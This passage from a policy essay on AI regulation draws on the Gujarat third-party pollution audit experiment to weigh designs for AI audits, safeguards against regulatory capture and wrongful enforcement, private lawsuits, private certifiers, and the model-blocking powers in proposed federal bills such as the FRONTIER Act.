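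Plants often paid less for an audit than the required measurements cost, so some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had never taken. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $500), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

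The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
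- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked less suspicious than very low ones would have. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent, or 23 percentage points.

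About six months after the last audits, the researchers also measured pollution in both groups and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants in the new one. This suggests that their incentives explained the false reports better than their character or skill did. The experiment can't show how much each of the new system's four parts contributed, because every plant in that system got all of them. The new system also didn't lead more plants to file, and roughly 30 percent in each group submitted no audit report in a given year.

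### Would it work for AI audits?

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and the market for AI audits is far smaller than the one they studied in Gujarat. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Akerman estimates that the Illinois law covers perhaps a dozen developers, and the supply of qualified auditors is also small. If there were only four auditors, a developer could offer all of them other work before the state randomly chose one. To prevent this, the state would have to forbid auditors to sell other services to developers, and some of the best might then give up auditing.

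Checking the auditors would be harder too. Two engineers who sample the same pipe within days of each other should get similar readings, but two AI auditors may honestly disagree about whether a company's safety case is convincing, even though they can rerun the same automated test. A bonus for agreeing with the second auditor would encourage the first to use the conventional method, even if it was outdated.

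With only 12 developers, repeating 20 percent of the annual audits would mean two or three repeats a year. Sampling individual claims would be better. If each audit covered 50 claims that a second auditor could verify, the same rate would produce 120 checks a year, and every developer would soon have some of its claims checked.

The improvement in the plants' behavior may carry over to AI less well than the improvement in the auditors' honesty. Gujarat's regulator already punished the worst polluters severely and could have their electricity cut off. An honest audit would give an AI developer less reason to change if the worst consequence were a $1 million fine.

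Even so, a state could easily copy the central pool by charging each developer a fee and paying the auditors itself, since the developers are rich and the audits would cost little by comparison. Random assignment would also help if the state could find enough independent auditors. Without these changes, Illinois will depend on safeguards much like those that failed in Gujarat before the experiment.

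### Making wrongful enforcement less likely

If an enforcer must warn a company and give it time to fix a problem before suing, the two can clear up misunderstandings out of court. California could have used such a warning to make OpenAI clarify the disputed passage in its framework after the Midas Project's complaint. But a company can ignore a promise until the warning arrives. California's consumer privacy law originally gave businesses 30 days to fix a violation before the state could sue, but voters removed that guarantee in 2020. A grace period also doesn't help when the harm can't be undone, as when someone steals a model's weights. A legislature could limit the grace period to breaches that the company reports itself and can still reverse.

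A fine does less damage than an injunction if the enforcer is wrong. Suppose a judge mistakenly decides that replacing an outdated test breaks a promise. An injunction would stop the replacement, but a company fined $5 million could still replace the test.

A company compares the fine with its own gain rather than with the public's loss. If releasing a model a month early earns it $200 million, a $1 million fine won't stop it. The FRONTIER Act would count each day of a violation separately, so a 100-day breach could cost $100 million. The bill would also allow injunctions, which make more sense when the harm would be irreversible.

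A cost-benefit test, like the one in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's backfit rule, can stop an enforcer from demanding safeguards that achieve little. The FRONTIER Act contains a version of this test, under which a company's safeguards are acceptable if the expected benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risk. The result depends on probabilities that nobody knows, and honest experts could easily differ by a factor of 100. Suppose a model will bring $1 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million and the model passes, but if the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model fails.

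An order that expires after a year can't keep an obsolete test in place for a decade, because the enforcer has to show that the order is still needed before renewing it. But expiry helps a captured official, who can let a useful order lapse without making a visible decision. Requiring officials to explain each renewal or lapse publicly would make this harder to hide.

### Making capture harder

Capture is harder when a developer has to influence several enforcers instead of one. Illinois, for example, could become a second enforcer of federal rules. Its law lets a state agency accept federal standards in place of its own, and Akerman notes that the attorney general might then enforce those standards even if the federal government declined to.

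The FRONTIER Act would also let state attorneys general sue when developers break their frameworks, but if the US attorney general sues over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait until the federal one ends. The state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A captured federal official could therefore block a determined state's case by filing a weak one, then delaying it for years or settling it cheaply.

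Another protection is to make officials publish their reasons, including their reasons for doing nothing. If California had to explain within 90 days why it had not acted on a complaint, outsiders could better judge whether the company named in the complaint had influenced it. The law would have to allow a delay when an explanation would reveal a confidential investigation. The main penalty for a bad explanation would be embarrassment, because American courts rarely review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. For federal agencies, the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should presume they cannot review such decisions.

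Limits on taking jobs in industry address the favors in Laffont and Tirole's model. Senior federal bank examiners, for instance, must wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised. The evidence for such limits is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined firms defending accused companies had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps to show off their skill. A year's wait would also set back an AI specialist more than a bank examiner, because the technology changes quickly, and some specialists would refuse the government job.

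Some proposals would place officials inside the companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for government hazard levels and for dedicated examiners like those who watch large banks and nuclear plants. Such examiners would see problems that an annual audit missed, but spending every day with the people they supervise could lead to capture. In 2009, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had been too deferential to banks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits this risk by normally moving its resident inspectors after seven years at a plant, and AI examiners might have to move sooner.

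### Should private groups be able to sue when officials do nothing?

If only an attorney general can sue, private groups can't delay a good project with a weak case, as some have done under environmental law. But nobody else can sue if the attorney general is captured. A legislature can't fully solve both problems, so it has to weigh how likely and how harmful each one is.

In the earlier error-cost example, which uses invented numbers, the competent official blocks 60 percent of harmful changes and 30 percent of beneficial ones. Suppose private groups are as accurate as the official, cost as much, and make their mistakes independently. If either the groups or the official could block a change, together they would block 84 percent of harmful changes, but also 51 percent of beneficial ones.

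When a harmful change does 10 units of harm and a beneficial one brings 3 units of benefit, allowing private suits alongside a competent official lowers the value of enforcement from 0.67 to 0.45 per proposal. Allowing them alongside a captured official raises it from −0.31 to 0.22. With these values, private suits are worth allowing if the chance that the official is captured is above about 30 percent.

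If harmful changes do 100 units of harm instead, private suits help even when the official is competent. If beneficial changes are also worth 100, private suits make things worse whether or not the official is captured. In reality, private groups may bring weaker cases than an official would, which would strengthen the argument for keeping them out.

Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, a private group must give the polluter and the government 60 days' notice before it sues over illegal pollution. The group can't bring its own suit if the government is already pursuing the polluter diligently in court. Private suits therefore matter mainly when officials have failed to act.

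A polluter can try to exploit this rule by arranging a friendly government suit. In 1992, Friends of the Earth told Laidlaw, which ran a waste incinerator in South Carolina, that it planned to sue over mercury in a river. Laidlaw asked the state to sue first. Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and the two sides settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. A federal judge ruled that the state had not pursued the case diligently and let the private suit go ahead. The judge later imposed a penalty of $405,800. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2000 that the group had standing.

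A similar rule for AI could let a private group sue a developer for breaking its framework only if the attorney general had received a complaint and done nothing for 60 days. A judge could decide whether any official suit was genuine. The law could also limit private groups to enforcing promises that are easy to check, such as running a named test, and let them seek fines payable to the state but not injunctions. A captured official would then have less power to protect a developer, and a group with a weak case couldn't delay a release.

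### Competing private regulators

Some reformers would move most supervision out of government. In a 2023 paper, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market for regulation. The government would set the required results and license several private regulators, and each developer would have to buy supervision from one of them. The regulators would compete to find cheap, effective ways to achieve those results, and the government would revoke the license of any that failed.

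This design could solve two of the problems that attorneys general face. Private regulators could pay enough to hire specialists, and they could replace an outdated test without waiting for a legislature or judge. However, the government must be able to tell whether a regulator is achieving the results. It can do this for car or food safety by counting crashes or poisonings, but with catastrophic AI risks, a lax regulator and a good one may have the same clean record until a disaster happens.

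Dean Ball's 2025 proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would make supervision by private certifiers voluntary. A developer could choose a certifier that the government had authorized. If the certifier confirmed that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would gain protection from negligence and similar claims over customers' misuse of its models. Ball argues that government standards would adapt too slowly, and that nobody yet knows which approach works best, so several should compete. The certifier would examine the whole company rather than each model, because developers now change models almost weekly.

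Critics object that developers would shop for lenient certifiers. Shopping would be worthwhile even if certifiers made only honest mistakes. Suppose each of five certifiers has a 20 percent chance of approving a dangerously weak safety program. If the mistakes are independent, a developer that can apply to all five has about a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one approval.

Credit ratings provide evidence of the same problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

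Ball's proposal has safeguards against such a race to the bottom, including government supervision of the certifiers. The government could also make developers disclose every rejected application. Assigning certifiers at random, as in Gujarat, would stop developers from shopping for a certifier, but it would also end the competition that Ball considers essential. Because the scheme is voluntary, a strict certifier also risks losing developers that forgo certification.

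The trade would also weaken private lawsuits as a check on capture. If a criminal used a certified model to hurt someone, the victim might be unable to sue the developer for carelessness, even if the certifier had been careless too. The protection would be easier to justify if the developer lost it whenever the certifier had ignored clear warnings.

The FRONTIER Act borrows part of this approach but does not protect the developers. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate and whether the company had followed them.

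Several details would make it harder for verifiers to be lenient. The verifier would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't have it softened first. The government could order a second assessment to check the findings, much like the repeat readings in Gujarat. The government would also have to revoke a verifier's license if the verifier's methods became obsolete. A federal watchdog would report to Congress each year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry.

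But the company would still choose its verifier. The bill would also shield licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. That might persuade more organizations to enter a tiny market, but it would leave losing a license as the main penalty for carelessness.

### Who could block a model under the bills in Congress?

The two most developed federal proposals would give the government a power that the state AI laws do not. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes one. The other is a Senate draft that the public knows only through press reports, including Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

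| | FRONTIER Act (House) | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who could block a model | Secretary of commerce | Federal government, with the extent of its power undecided |
| Reason required | Imminent catastrophic risk | Government considers the model unsafe |
| Company's protection | Notice and a chance to fix the problem if time allows, a hearing and court review | Challenge in federal court |
| Time limit | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable on a new finding | Not public |
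| Effect on state laws | Bars new duties on the same subjects | Overrides state AI laws |
| Status in December 2026 | Not passed, and sponsors are rewriting it | No bill announced after talks stalled in September |

The FRONTIER Act contains several of the protections against wrongful enforcement. The secretary would have to justify an order in writing, say what would end it, and bear the burden of proof at a hearing. A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day.

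The trigger is much less precise. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk" but doesn't specify how likely the catastrophe must be. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) criticizes shutdown proposals for leaving unclear who decides, what the order shuts off and when it is justified. The FRONTIER Act clearly specifies who decides and requires each order to identify what it shuts off, but it largely leaves the secretary to judge when an order is justified.

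The secretary could also act, or refuse to act, against the advice of the department's own AI security chief. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary would only have to consider issuing an order. No other federal official could restrict the model on that ground. A captured secretary could therefore let a serious breach go unaddressed.

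Ordering a smaller correction would not be simple. A verifier could recommend changes, and the company would have to say within 14 days what it intended to do. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting the recommendations, though later rules might require some changes. If the company had broken its own framework, an attorney general could ask a court for an injunction.

The Senate draft would go further by imposing a duty of care that required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that negotiators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. As under the EU's AI Act, an official could then act against a company that had kept all its promises, but would have to decide which steps were reasonable.

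More than a dozen groups, including two of the nonprofits suing the five developers, asked senators in September to have the government set binding standards, require independent audits and let states adopt stricter rules. Their plan, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), would keep the states as a check if the federal regulator were captured. Both proposals in the table would weaken that check.

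Neither proposal is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The Senate talks among John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). On November 19, a bipartisan group of House members released an outline of another bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

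Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends on January 3, 2027 will expire. Members of the next Congress want stricter rules, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that their bills would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.
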